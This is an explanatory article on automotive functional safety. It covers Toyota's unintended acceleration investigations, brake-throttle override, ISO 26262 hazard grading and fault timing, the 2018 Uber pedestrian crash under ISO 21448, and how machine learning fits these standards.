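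Toyota's control unit also cut fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either pedal sensor indicated a released pedal, even if the throttle was open. A fault could defeat this protection only by making both sensors give believable readings of a pressed pedal at the same time.

NASA found half of such a fault in one complainant's car. A tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows from tin plating, had partly shorted the pedal's two sensor signals together. Under certain conditions, the short weakened the limp-home mode the next time the driver started the car. A second, very specific electrical fault could then in theory open the throttle without leaving a trouble code. NASA did not link any runaway to this pair of faults.

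NASA looked for any software path by which the main processor could open the throttle more than 5 degrees with the pedal released and leave no trace. It ran automated analysis tools on more than 280,000 lines of code and found no such path.

Many drivers also reported that braking had no effect. NASA found no electrical way for the throttle system to disable the brakes. However, pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that assists braking. NHTSA showed that a Camry without that assistance could still slow at a quarter of *g* from speeds up to 30 mph if the driver pressed the pedal with about 500 newtons. This is much more force than drivers are used to applying, which may explain why some thought the brakes had failed.

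When the study came out, US transportation secretary Ray LaHood announced that "the verdict is in" and that Toyota's electronics were not to blame for high-speed unintended acceleration. NASA had been more careful, writing in a passage quoted by Kane and colleagues that a lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of testing can show that electronics and software are free of errors.

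Kane and colleagues also objected that NASA had not carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each part of a system fails, and that the many redactions in the published version prevented outsiders from repeating the work. They objected, too, that the analysis of warranty claims, which the investigators used to play down tin whiskers, came from Exponent, a firm that Toyota's lawyers had hired. Finally, Kane and colleagues pointed out that a low probability for one car can still mean many events in a fleet. At NASA's estimate of one report per 100,000 vehicles a year, ten million cars would produce 100 reports annually.

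These are good reasons not to treat the study as ruling out an electronic cause. But they don't identify one for any particular crash, and the reply offers none beyond the mechanisms NASA had already described.

### The testimony in the Bookout trial

A civil trial in Oklahoma in 2013 examined the software in more detail. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped out of control and crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, studied Toyota's source code and testified for the plaintiffs.

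Such software runs as a set of tasks, programs that take turns on the processor. Barr testified that one task both calculated the throttle command and carried out many of the fail-safe checks, and that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop it while the other tasks kept running. The watchdog could miss the failure because it did not monitor each task separately, and the throttle could stay open. According to vehicle tests Barr described, a driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have to take their foot completely off the brake, which hardly anyone in a runaway car would do, before a fail-safe ended the acceleration.

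The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Barr's evidence is compatible with most of what NASA found. NASA searched for paths through the code that would open the throttle, and noted that the software protected its throttle variables by storing several copies. These copies are of little use once the task that should act on them has stopped. NASA also listed as a hypothetical cause a main processor malfunction that the monitor does not detect, and Barr described a specific way this could happen.

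The tests showed how the car behaved after testers deliberately stopped the task. They could not show how often memory corruption would stop it on the road, or that this had happened in Bookout's car, because a stopped task leaves no lasting trace. The verdict doesn't settle either question, since a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not.

### The brake pedal as a gate on the accelerator

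Brake-throttle override counters unintended acceleration without identifying its cause. If the driver is pressing the brake pedal, the control unit ignores or reduces the power requested through the accelerator. In the San Diego crash, the trapped accelerator pedal would have kept signaling full power, but an override would very likely have let the brakes stop the car.

The simplest rule, "no power while the brake is pressed", would also cut power when drivers press both pedals on purpose, as some do to position a trailer. NHTSA found that some manufacturers check further conditions, such as speed, engine speed, how far the brake pedal has moved, and which pedal the driver pressed first. A driver who brakes and then presses the accelerator at very low speed probably means to do both. Pressing the brake while the accelerator is already down looks more like an emergency. Some systems also wait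 about a second before overriding the accelerator.

The override can't help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake and never touches the brake, because its condition is then never met.

In 2012 NHTSA proposed to require an override in new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) with electronic throttles. These vehicles would have had to stop within a set distance with the accelerator still applied. The agency expected little cost because almost all light vehicles of the 2012 model year already had the feature. It left the design details open so that existing systems could pass.

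The proposal would also have written electronic throttles into Standard No. 124, but only for disconnected or shorted components and wiring. Faults inside the control unit, such as a stopped task like the one Barr described, would have remained outside the standard. NHTSA compared these faults to faults in the fuel-metering parts of a carburettor, which the standard had always excluded, and it considered further requirements premature while research continued. Volpe later analysed throttle faults with the methods of ISO 26262.

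NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2019. Drivers kept the overrides that manufacturers had already fitted, but no federal rule requires a new car to have an override or sets a performance test for it.

### Failing together

NASA observed that an override offers a broad defence against unwanted engine power, whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or in the software. This is clearly right for a trapped pedal, but for a software failure it depends on where the override runs. NHTSA describes the override as a function of the engine control system. If it runs in the same task as the throttle calculation, it stops when that task stops and cannot reduce power when the driver presses the brake.

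A monitor protects only against failures that do not also disable it. Suppose a throttle controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor is out of action one time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous failure goes uncaught once in 100 million hours. If 1 percent of the controller's failures also disable the monitor, dangerous failures go uncaught about once in 9 million hours, roughly eleven times as often. Making the monitor more reliable would then barely help, because about 90 percent of the uncaught failures would come from that 1 percent.

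Engineers therefore have to identify what the monitor shares with the function it checks. A separate processor removes one shared part, but the patent *Method and apparatus for electronic throttle monitoring* describes a monitor that independently processes the same inputs as the main controller, so false inputs would cause errors in both. The power supply is another shared part, so the E-Gas guidelines require the shutoff paths to withstand a defective one.

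The three levels remain in use. Gravagnone applied them to an actuator graded ASIL C, the second-highest grade. Control engineers call a similar pairing of a complex controller and a simple backup the Simplex architecture. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, asked whether safety-certified microcontrollers could replace the levels. Many of these chips have lockstep cores, two processors that execute the same instructions while a circuit compares the results. Lockstep detects a flipped bit in one core within moments, much faster than asking a question every 200 milliseconds would. But if a programmer gets the torque formula wrong, both cores calculate the same wrong torque, and the circuit finds no difference.

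## ISO 26262: deriving safety requirements from hazards, from 2011

ISO 26262, first published in November 2011, gives engineers a method for deciding how much monitoring a powered door or a steering motor needs, which the E-Gas concept for engine monitoring does not. *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (Martin, Tschabuschnig and Watzenig, 2017) describes the standard as the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard for industry. Engineers following ISO 26262 start from the ways a system could hurt people, grade each one, and derive requirements from the grades.

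*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020), a Volpe study for NHTSA, works through the first steps for a generic design of an electric car's accelerator. Its requirements are examples, and NHTSA does not require anyone to follow them.

### From the item to its hazards

Engineers start with the item definition, which sets out what the system does and where it ends. Volpe's item runs from the accelerator pedal to the power supply of the electric motor. It has 19 functions, such as reporting the pedal's position and letting the brake override the accelerator. An electric motor can turn either way without a gearbox, so the item also controls whether the car goes forwards or backwards.

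The study gives much less attention to what lies outside the boundary. It assumes that cruise control and other systems send correct torque requests, although Mauser and Thurner had found that such requests caused most of the remaining runaway risk in their throttle designs. Volpe's remedy is to require the sending system to check its own requests, which works only if someone passes the requirement on to the team that builds the cruise control.

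To find hazards, the engineers applied seven guidewords, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "locked function", to each of the 19 functions, and identified 132 malfunctions. For the function that reports the pedal's position, "locked" means that the reported value stays the same when the pedal moves. If it sticks at "half pressed", the car stays under power after the driver lifts their foot.

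Analysts using a second method, systems-theoretic process analysis, start from the commands that a controller gives and identify when each would be unsafe. For example, the command that switches on the brake-throttle override can be involved in two hazards. If both pedals are down at 10 mph or more and the controller doesn't give the command, the car may run away. If the controller gives it when the driver is pressing only the accelerator, the car loses power.

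The two methods gave similar results, which the engineers merged into seven hazards.

| Hazard | ASIL |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled propulsion | D (B for a feature that works only at zero speed) |
| Insufficient propulsion | C |
| Movement in an unintended direction | C |
| Loss or reduction of power, or stalling | D |
| Insufficient deceleration | C |
| Driver's command overriding an active safety system | D |
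| Electric shock | B |

Loss of power and unintended acceleration are both rated ASIL D, so an engineer who cut the motor at every doubtful signal would exchange one hazard for another with the same rating.

### How the grades work

ASILs range from A (lowest) to D (highest). Quality management (QM) ranks below A and covers hazards that need no safety measures beyond ordinary good development. Analysts rate each hazard in a given driving situation on three scales.

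| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
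| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

Exposure is the chance of being in the situation, such as driving fast in heavy traffic. It has nothing to do with how often the electronics fail. ISO 26262 combines the classes in a lookup table, but adding up the numbers gives the same answer as long as none of them is zero:

- *S* + *E* + *C* = 10 gives ASIL D;
- 9 gives C;
- 8 gives B;
- 7 gives A;
- 6 or less gives QM.

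Moving one class up or down on any scale therefore moves the grade by one step. A zero on any scale means the hazard needs no ASIL in that situation.

Volpe's engineers drew up 69 driving situations, most by combining ten variables such as speed, traffic, visibility and road surface. A hazard takes the highest grade it receives in any situation. Uncontrolled propulsion gets its highest grade when the car is driving at 100 to 130 km/h in good conditions. Cars spend more than 10 percent of their operating time in this situation (E4), a crash could well be fatal (S3), and unwanted torque at the rear wheels can make the car unstable (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. The engineers considered the same situation easier to control in a front-wheel-drive car (C2), which would give ASIL C.

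A dangerous situation can get a modest grade if it is rare. Losing power above 130 km/h, in heavy traffic on a slippery road with poor visibility, scores S3 and C3. But these conditions make up only about 1 percent of operating time (E2), so the result is ASIL B.

An ASIL grade applies to a hazard and to the requirements that engineers derive from it. Calling a product an "ASIL D computer" leaves out what the computer is supposed to prevent. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from a British engineering consultancy, says that people too readily use the term without its context.

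### A lower grade that depends on a gate

A hill-holder stops a car from rolling back when the driver releases the brake on a slope. It works only at zero speed, so Volpe's engineers rated uncontrolled propulsion for such features only in situations where the car starts from rest. In the worst of these, a car is waiting in a busy car park with the brake applied when a fault produces enough torque to overcome the brake, and the car hits a pedestrian. The ratings E4, S2 and C2 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

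This holds only if the feature is inactive at speed. If the speed signal falsely reads zero at 110 km/h, the hill-holder can become active on a motorway, and a fault in it could cause the crash that was rated ASIL D. The check that keeps the feature off must therefore meet ASIL D, even if the rest of the feature's software needs only ASIL B. Volpe's requirements set ASIL D for checking the vehicle-speed signal.

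The lower grade also assumes that the car doesn't reach high speed after the fault begins. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, a car goes from rest to 40 km/h in under six seconds. The gate therefore has to keep checking the speed and end the feature's control of the motor as soon as the car moves when it shouldn't.

The minibus door is rated the same way. Opening unexpectedly at a bus stop might rate fairly low, but the speed gate must meet the grade for a door that opens at 80 km/h. If a later software update let the door open while the bus was rolling, the engineers would have to redo the rating.

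### When analysts disagree

Becker and colleagues report that Volpe's analysts disagreed on the exposure and controllability grades for insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration because they lacked objective data. Crash databases can support a severity rating, and recordings of everyday driving could supply exposure figures, but Becker and colleagues found no public statistics on controllability. ISO 26262 bases the controllability rating on what average drivers, or most drivers, can manage, but it doesn't define their abilities.

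The driver's attention makes this harder still. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a related study by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, splits Level 2 automation into two cases, depending on whether the driver is engaged and can take over at once. A fault that an attentive driver corrects easily could be uncontrollable for one who is looking at a phone. An analyst who assumes an attentive driver therefore gets a lower ASIL for the same car.

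The exposure rating depends partly on how finely analysts divide driving situations. If fast driving in good weather takes up 12 percent of operating time, it is rated E4. Splitting it into heavy and light traffic, at 6 percent each, would make both situations E3 and lower an ASIL D rating to ASIL C. The danger would be unchanged, so analysts need to define situations broadly enough to avoid this.

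Analysts also make simple mistakes. One row of Volpe's worksheets gives ASIL A to a situation rated S3, E3 and C2, but the standard's table gives ASIL B for that combination. The mistake didn't change the hazard's grade, because another situation had already set it. Even without mistakes, two competent teams can differ by a grade, so the letter is less exact than it looks. The written reasons behind a rating are probably more useful than the letter, because another engineer can challenge them.

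### Safety goals and safe states

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that carries the hazard's ASIL. For uncontrolled propulsion, Volpe's goal is to mitigate any unwanted acceleration that exceeds a certain value for longer than a certain time. The study leaves both numbers to the manufacturer.

The engineers then choose safe states. An accelerator system needs several, because the best response depends on what still works. Volpe's pairings include the following.

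| Fault | Response | Warning light |
|---|---|---|
| The logic that ranks competing torque requests fails | Ignore requests from other systems | Amber |
| The calculated torque exceeds the car's stability limits | Cap torque at its level just before the fault | Amber |
| One of two pedal sensors fails | Follow the pedal, but build up torque more slowly | Amber |
| Both pedal sensors fail | Drive at limited speed without using the pedal | Red |
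| The low-voltage power supply fails | Produce no torque | Red |

Each response has a drawback. Ignoring other systems, for instance, means ignoring automatic emergency braking's command to cut motor torque. Several of these states also resemble the hazards they are meant to prevent, since a car that limits its own torque has lost power. Becker and colleagues answer that in a safe state the reduction is controlled and the driver knows about it, whereas a hazard may come suddenly and without warning. That difference is real on an empty road but may be small for a driver who is overtaking a lorry.

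### From requirements to mechanisms

Functional safety requirements specify what the system must do to meet each goal, and engineers allocate them to parts of the design. Volpe's study lists 202 example requirements. Of these, 112 follow from the steps described so far, which ISO 26262 calls the concept phase, and 49 of those 112 concern the main control module.

The derivation for one part of the pedal starts with the hazard of uncontrolled propulsion. The safety goal is to mitigate this hazard at ASIL D. One requirement derived from the goal is that the control module must check the pedal reading for validity and plausibility. The safety mechanism, which carries out the check, could be a comparison of two sensors. For errors in the torque calculation, Volpe's worksheets list the three-level monitoring of E-Gas.

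The other 90 requirements go beyond the concept phase. Many concern the physical design, such as protection from vibration, moisture and mould. A few lie outside ISO 26262, because the standard covers only electrical and electronic malfunctions. One of these is that accessories placed in the driver's foot well must not obstruct the pedals. The trapped pedal in the San Diego crash would therefore have been outside the standard, even though it led to the same uncontrolled propulsion that is rated ASIL D when electronics cause it.

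### Targets for hardware failures

Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for it. Engineers usually quote these values:

| Target for each safety goal | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the goal per hour of operation | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | Below 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
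| Latent-fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |

At ASIL B they are recommendations. According to ISO, the 2018 edition updated the targets for the architecture metrics (the last two rows), so a designer should take the values from the current Part 5 of the standard.

The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot directly violate the safety goal, either because a mechanism catches them or because they are harmless on their own. The latent-fault metric covers faults that become dangerous only in combination with a second fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines a latent fault as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver doesn't notice in time. One example is the failed cut-off switch that the E-Gas shutoff test checks for.

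Suppose the pedal electronics fail dangerously 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> times per hour. If the checks catch 97 percent of these failures, 1.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour remain, which is too many for ASIL D. At 99 percent, 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> remain, which meets the target but uses half of it, leaving the other half for the motor electronics and everything else that could violate the same safety goal.

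A system that only just meets the ASIL D target of 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour will still fail in a large fleet. Ten million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 4 billion hours, so they would violate the safety goal 40 times a year, though most violations might not end in a crash.

The hardware targets don't cover software errors, so meeting them is no evidence that the code is correct. A programming mistake has no failure rate in this sense, because the software does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. For software, the standard instead calls for more rigorous development and testing as the ASIL rises.

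### How quickly the car must react

The system must detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the 2018 edition measures this interval up to the earliest possible hazardous event.

In this example, a car is at rest with a person standing 1 metre in front of it. A fault makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s². The system takes *t* seconds to detect the fault, cut the motor's torque and apply the brakes, which then slow the car at 4 m/s².

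- While accelerating, the car covers ½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres and reaches a speed of 2*t*.
- While braking, it covers (2*t*)² / (2 × 4) = 0.5*t*² metres.
- It stops just short of the person if 1.5*t*² = 1, which gives *t* ≈ 0.82 seconds.

Detection and reaction together must therefore take no more than about 0.82 seconds. Without intervention, the car would hit the person after 1 second, at about 7 km/h. An engineer who counts the collision as the hazardous event gets a fault-tolerant time interval of 1 second. But a system that began braking after 0.9 seconds would meet that limit and still hit the person at nearly 5 km/h. The engineer must either subtract time for the braking or place the hazardous event at the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision.

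*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide up the fault tolerant time interval but gives very little guidance on how.

Volpe leaves most time limits open in its study, but notes that some companies allow 200 milliseconds to reach a safe state when the control module can no longer control the torque. In the example, the car would have moved 4 centimetres by then and be rolling at 0.4 metres per second. If the system only cut the torque, without applying the brakes, the driver would still have more than two seconds to press the brake pedal, so a fast cut-off can let most drivers control a situation that none could control otherwise.

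### Time for filtering out false alarms

Filtering uses part of the same 0.82 seconds. If cutting the torque and applying the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, about half a second remains for detection. That is enough for 25 checks spaced 20 milliseconds apart, including the wait for the first check after the fault.

The software should use some of that time, because false alarms are dangerous too. Volpe's analysis includes a motor controller that wrongly detects overheating and cuts the motor's power. Loss of power is an ASIL D hazard, so a monitor that reacts too readily can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

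Suppose electrical noise spoils one check in 1,000, at random. Software that reacted to a single bad check would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. If it waited for three bad checks in a row, it would raise one about every 5,600 hours. Waiting for five would stretch that to more than 5 billion hours and add a delay of only about 0.1 seconds.

Real disturbances can span several checks. A loose connector that drops out for 150 milliseconds spoils at least seven checks in a row, and the filter misclassifies it as a permanent fault. A longer filter would tolerate the dropout, but a real fault would also act for longer before the filter confirmed it.

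A graded response eases the conflict. At the first bad check, the software can cap the torque at its level just before the fault, which is one of Volpe's safe states. The cap keeps a stationary car with no torque still, and lets a car on the motorway keep pulling about as hard as before. The software then has time to confirm the fault before it does anything drastic.

### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

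Developing a part to ASIL D is expensive, and sometimes no suitable part exists. ASIL decomposition lets engineers meet a requirement with two independent elements at lower grades, each able to meet it alone. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The hardware targets for the safety goal stay at D.

Volpe's study suggests that the hill-holder check both the vehicle speed from the brake system and the speed of the electric motor, and work only if both are zero. If each signal met ASIL B and the two were independent, a single failed sensor could not switch the feature on at 110 km/h.

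Making the redundant elements independent is the hard part. Volpe requires that a failure in one element's power supply or communication path not affect the other's. If the engineers cannot demonstrate independence, they have to apply the higher grade to everything. Two identical sensors with identical software are not independent because, as Microchip points out, both copies would have the same faulty behaviour.

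Both speed signals depend on the wheels turning. The motor drives the wheels through fixed gears, so when the wheels lock on ice, the motor stops too, and both signals correctly read zero while the car slides. Decomposition protects against a broken sensor, but no sensor has broken here, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

### Keeping QM software out of the way

A control unit often runs software of different grades. In the minibus, one computer might run both the door gate and the courtesy lights, and the lights are only QM. ISO 26262 then requires engineers either to develop all the software to the highest grade present or to show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement.

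The lighting program could interfere with the door in several ways. A bug could make it write past the end of its own memory and replace the stored speed with zero, so the door gate would treat the vehicle as stationary. The program could get stuck in a loop and use up the processor's time, so the gate would never run. Or it could flood the network with messages and delay the speed signal.

Each of these has a standard remedy. Memory-protection hardware blocks a program from writing outside its memory area, and the operating system can stop a program that runs past its time limit. Checksums and sequence numbers reveal corrupted or missing messages. These protections must meet the door's grade because the gate depends on them.

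Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than the independence that decomposition needs. It requires that a failure in one element not cause a failure in the other. Independence also requires that no shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply, make both fail. A power cut that stops both the lights and the door gate is not a reason to separate them, provided the door stays shut without power.

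Separation also does not make QM data reliable. If the entertainment system supplies a satellite position to confirm that the minibus has stopped, perfect memory protection only guarantees that the position reaches the door gate as sent. The position may still be wrong, so the gate cannot rely on it alone.

### The second edition and the third

The second edition, published in December 2018, is still current. It extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and trailers, so it covers the minibus. Automotive IQ's *ISO 26262 functional safety standard* lists twelve parts, including one on semiconductors and one on motorcycles. ISO (2018) also mentions more guidance on dependent failures, which undermine decomposition.

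A third edition is in development but is taking longer than expected. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put its release in 2027 at the earliest. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, now gives the second quarter of 2028, with a second draft due at the end of 2026.

Little about its content is settled. According to *Road vehicles*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, the title of Part 3 will change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The item itself has become harder to define. HORIBA MIRA points out that the standard was developed around separate systems such as braking and steering, whereas newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Engineers must then decide where one item ends and the next begins, and freedom from interference becomes harder to show.

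Omnex also lists gaps it thinks the committees should close, including the validation of neural networks and their training data, the handover between car and driver, and the timing of safety checks that run while the car is driving. These are a consultancy's suggestions, and the committees may leave some to other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI.

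## Hazards without a fault: misread surroundings and ISO 21448, from 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

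### What the car perceived

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. From then on, the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
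| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. One position gives neither speed nor direction, so the software usually treated the object as stationary at first. If the classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted the normal behavior for that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles is to follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after tracking that person consistently as a pedestrian, and it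 never classified the woman as one.

The old positions would have been useful whatever the label. They moved steadily from left to right, towards the car's lane.

### The rule for braking

The system applied a separate check before braking hard. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the hazard remained, the system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

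Uber added the pause because it was worried about false alarms, which is also why engineers filter a pedal signal. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres during a one-second pause. In Tempe the pause began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left, too late to avoid the collision, so the system sounded the alert. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

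Removing the pause would not have stopped the car in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once, it would still have reached that point at roughly 35 mph under the 5 m/s³ limit, or roughly 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. The software lost the most valuable time earlier, while it was predicting the wrong path.

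The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are probably optimistic. But in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

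The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The braking gate also failed. Its software applied the rule as written, but to an incorrect model of the road that represented a woman crossing the lanes as a stationary object or as a cyclist riding along the next lane.

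### Why ISO 26262 did not cover this

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, explains that the older standard assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. Uber's system did not deviate from its design, which made no allowance for jaywalkers, so a test against that design would have passed. Comparing the outputs of two lockstep processors would not have revealed the problem either, because both would have computed the same wrong path.

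Discarding the old positions could be considered a design fault, and ISO 26262 does cover systematic faults. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies can be read as systematic faults, but says they need different measures. That argument is weak for the discarded positions, which a good design review might have caught, but much stronger for the changing classifications. No reviewer can find those by comparing code with a specification, because no specification describes how every person pushing a bicycle looks to a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

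### The concepts of ISO 21448

ISO issued the first version of ISO 21448 in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. The full standard followed in June 2022. It widened the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring vehicles after sale. According to ISO, a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has malfunctioned but the function is insufficient or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It applies to series-production vehicles, not prototypes like Uber's, but its terms describe the crash well.

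A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in technical performance. Uber's system had both kinds, since its specification left out people who cross outside a crosswalk and its perception software could not classify this pedestrian reliably.

A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. The weakness is poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a car. In Tempe, the triggering condition was presumably a person walking a bicycle across several lanes. The weakness had been present but dormant on every earlier trip, much as a stuck brake switch has no effect while the driver is pressing the pedal.

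Misuse can be direct or indirect. Direct misuse helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and it doesn't respond to a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system misuses it indirectly. Sleeping doesn't make the system steer badly, but it leaves nobody to correct it. The Tempe operator's phone use had the same effect.

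The standard excludes deliberate abuse. A draft listed by DIN gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. This boundary is debatable, since a manufacturer can foresee such tricks as easily as it can foresee a driver falling asleep.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, numbers the hazardous areas 2 and 3.

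| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They look for triggering conditions by analysis, then test the known scenarios in simulation, on tracks and on roads. To find unknown ones, they drive on public roads for long periods. A newly discovered hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the developers then improve the system, restrict its use or make it hand control to the driver, and tests show that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1.

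Uber's response to the crash followed this pattern. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking, and it removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also restricted the system, cutting its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and limiting tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

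Yet the scenario was already known. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them with motorised pedestrian dummies. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Jaywalking therefore belonged in area 2 from the start, and more test driving would not have helped unless someone told the software designers what the operators had experienced.

The areas can also grow again. If developers make a detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer people, the vehicle may start braking for shadows, and a scenario that was harmless becomes hazardous. They therefore have to repeat the old tests after each change. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, says in *Automotive Industry Insights* that the aim is safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones, so developers have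 to make Area 3 small but need not empty it.

### Where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning

Six months before the Tempe crash, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how well the standard suits learned components and found five problem areas.

The deepest problem is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can fully specify what a component should do and check each stage of development against that specification. A training set replaces the specification with examples, which are always incomplete. Salay and colleagues suspected that nobody can fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, because people themselves learn such categories partly from examples. A partial specification, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, can still filter out some false detections, but it cannot reveal a person the network has missed.

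Many of the required methods also assume written code. The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and about 40 percent of those 34 do not apply to a learned component. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which is irrelevant to a neural network. Fault injection still works, since a tester can break links in the network or change its weights. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier to understand, and let developers choose a suitable way to achieve it.

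They also found new types of fault, including flaws in the training set, the network's structure and the learning algorithm, but no new types of failure. Whatever the fault, the component fails by giving a wrong output for some input, as ordinary software does.

New hazards can arise without any fault, for example when a driver trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted a broader definition of "hazard". They also advised against encouraging end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because it leaves no separate components for an assessor to examine.

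ISO 26262 kept the word "malfunctioning" in its 2018 definition of a hazard. ISO 21448 uses the same definition with "hazardous" in its place, so it also covers hazards that arise when a driver trusts the system too much. ISO 21448 also covers insufficiencies of AI algorithms, although its dedicated guidance on machine learning is in an annex that contains no requirements. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists this annex alongside ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses errors in the trained model.

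*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement and adapts it to supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires developers to justify the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of their training sets. A set with no night-time images, for example, would be incomplete for a car that drives at night.

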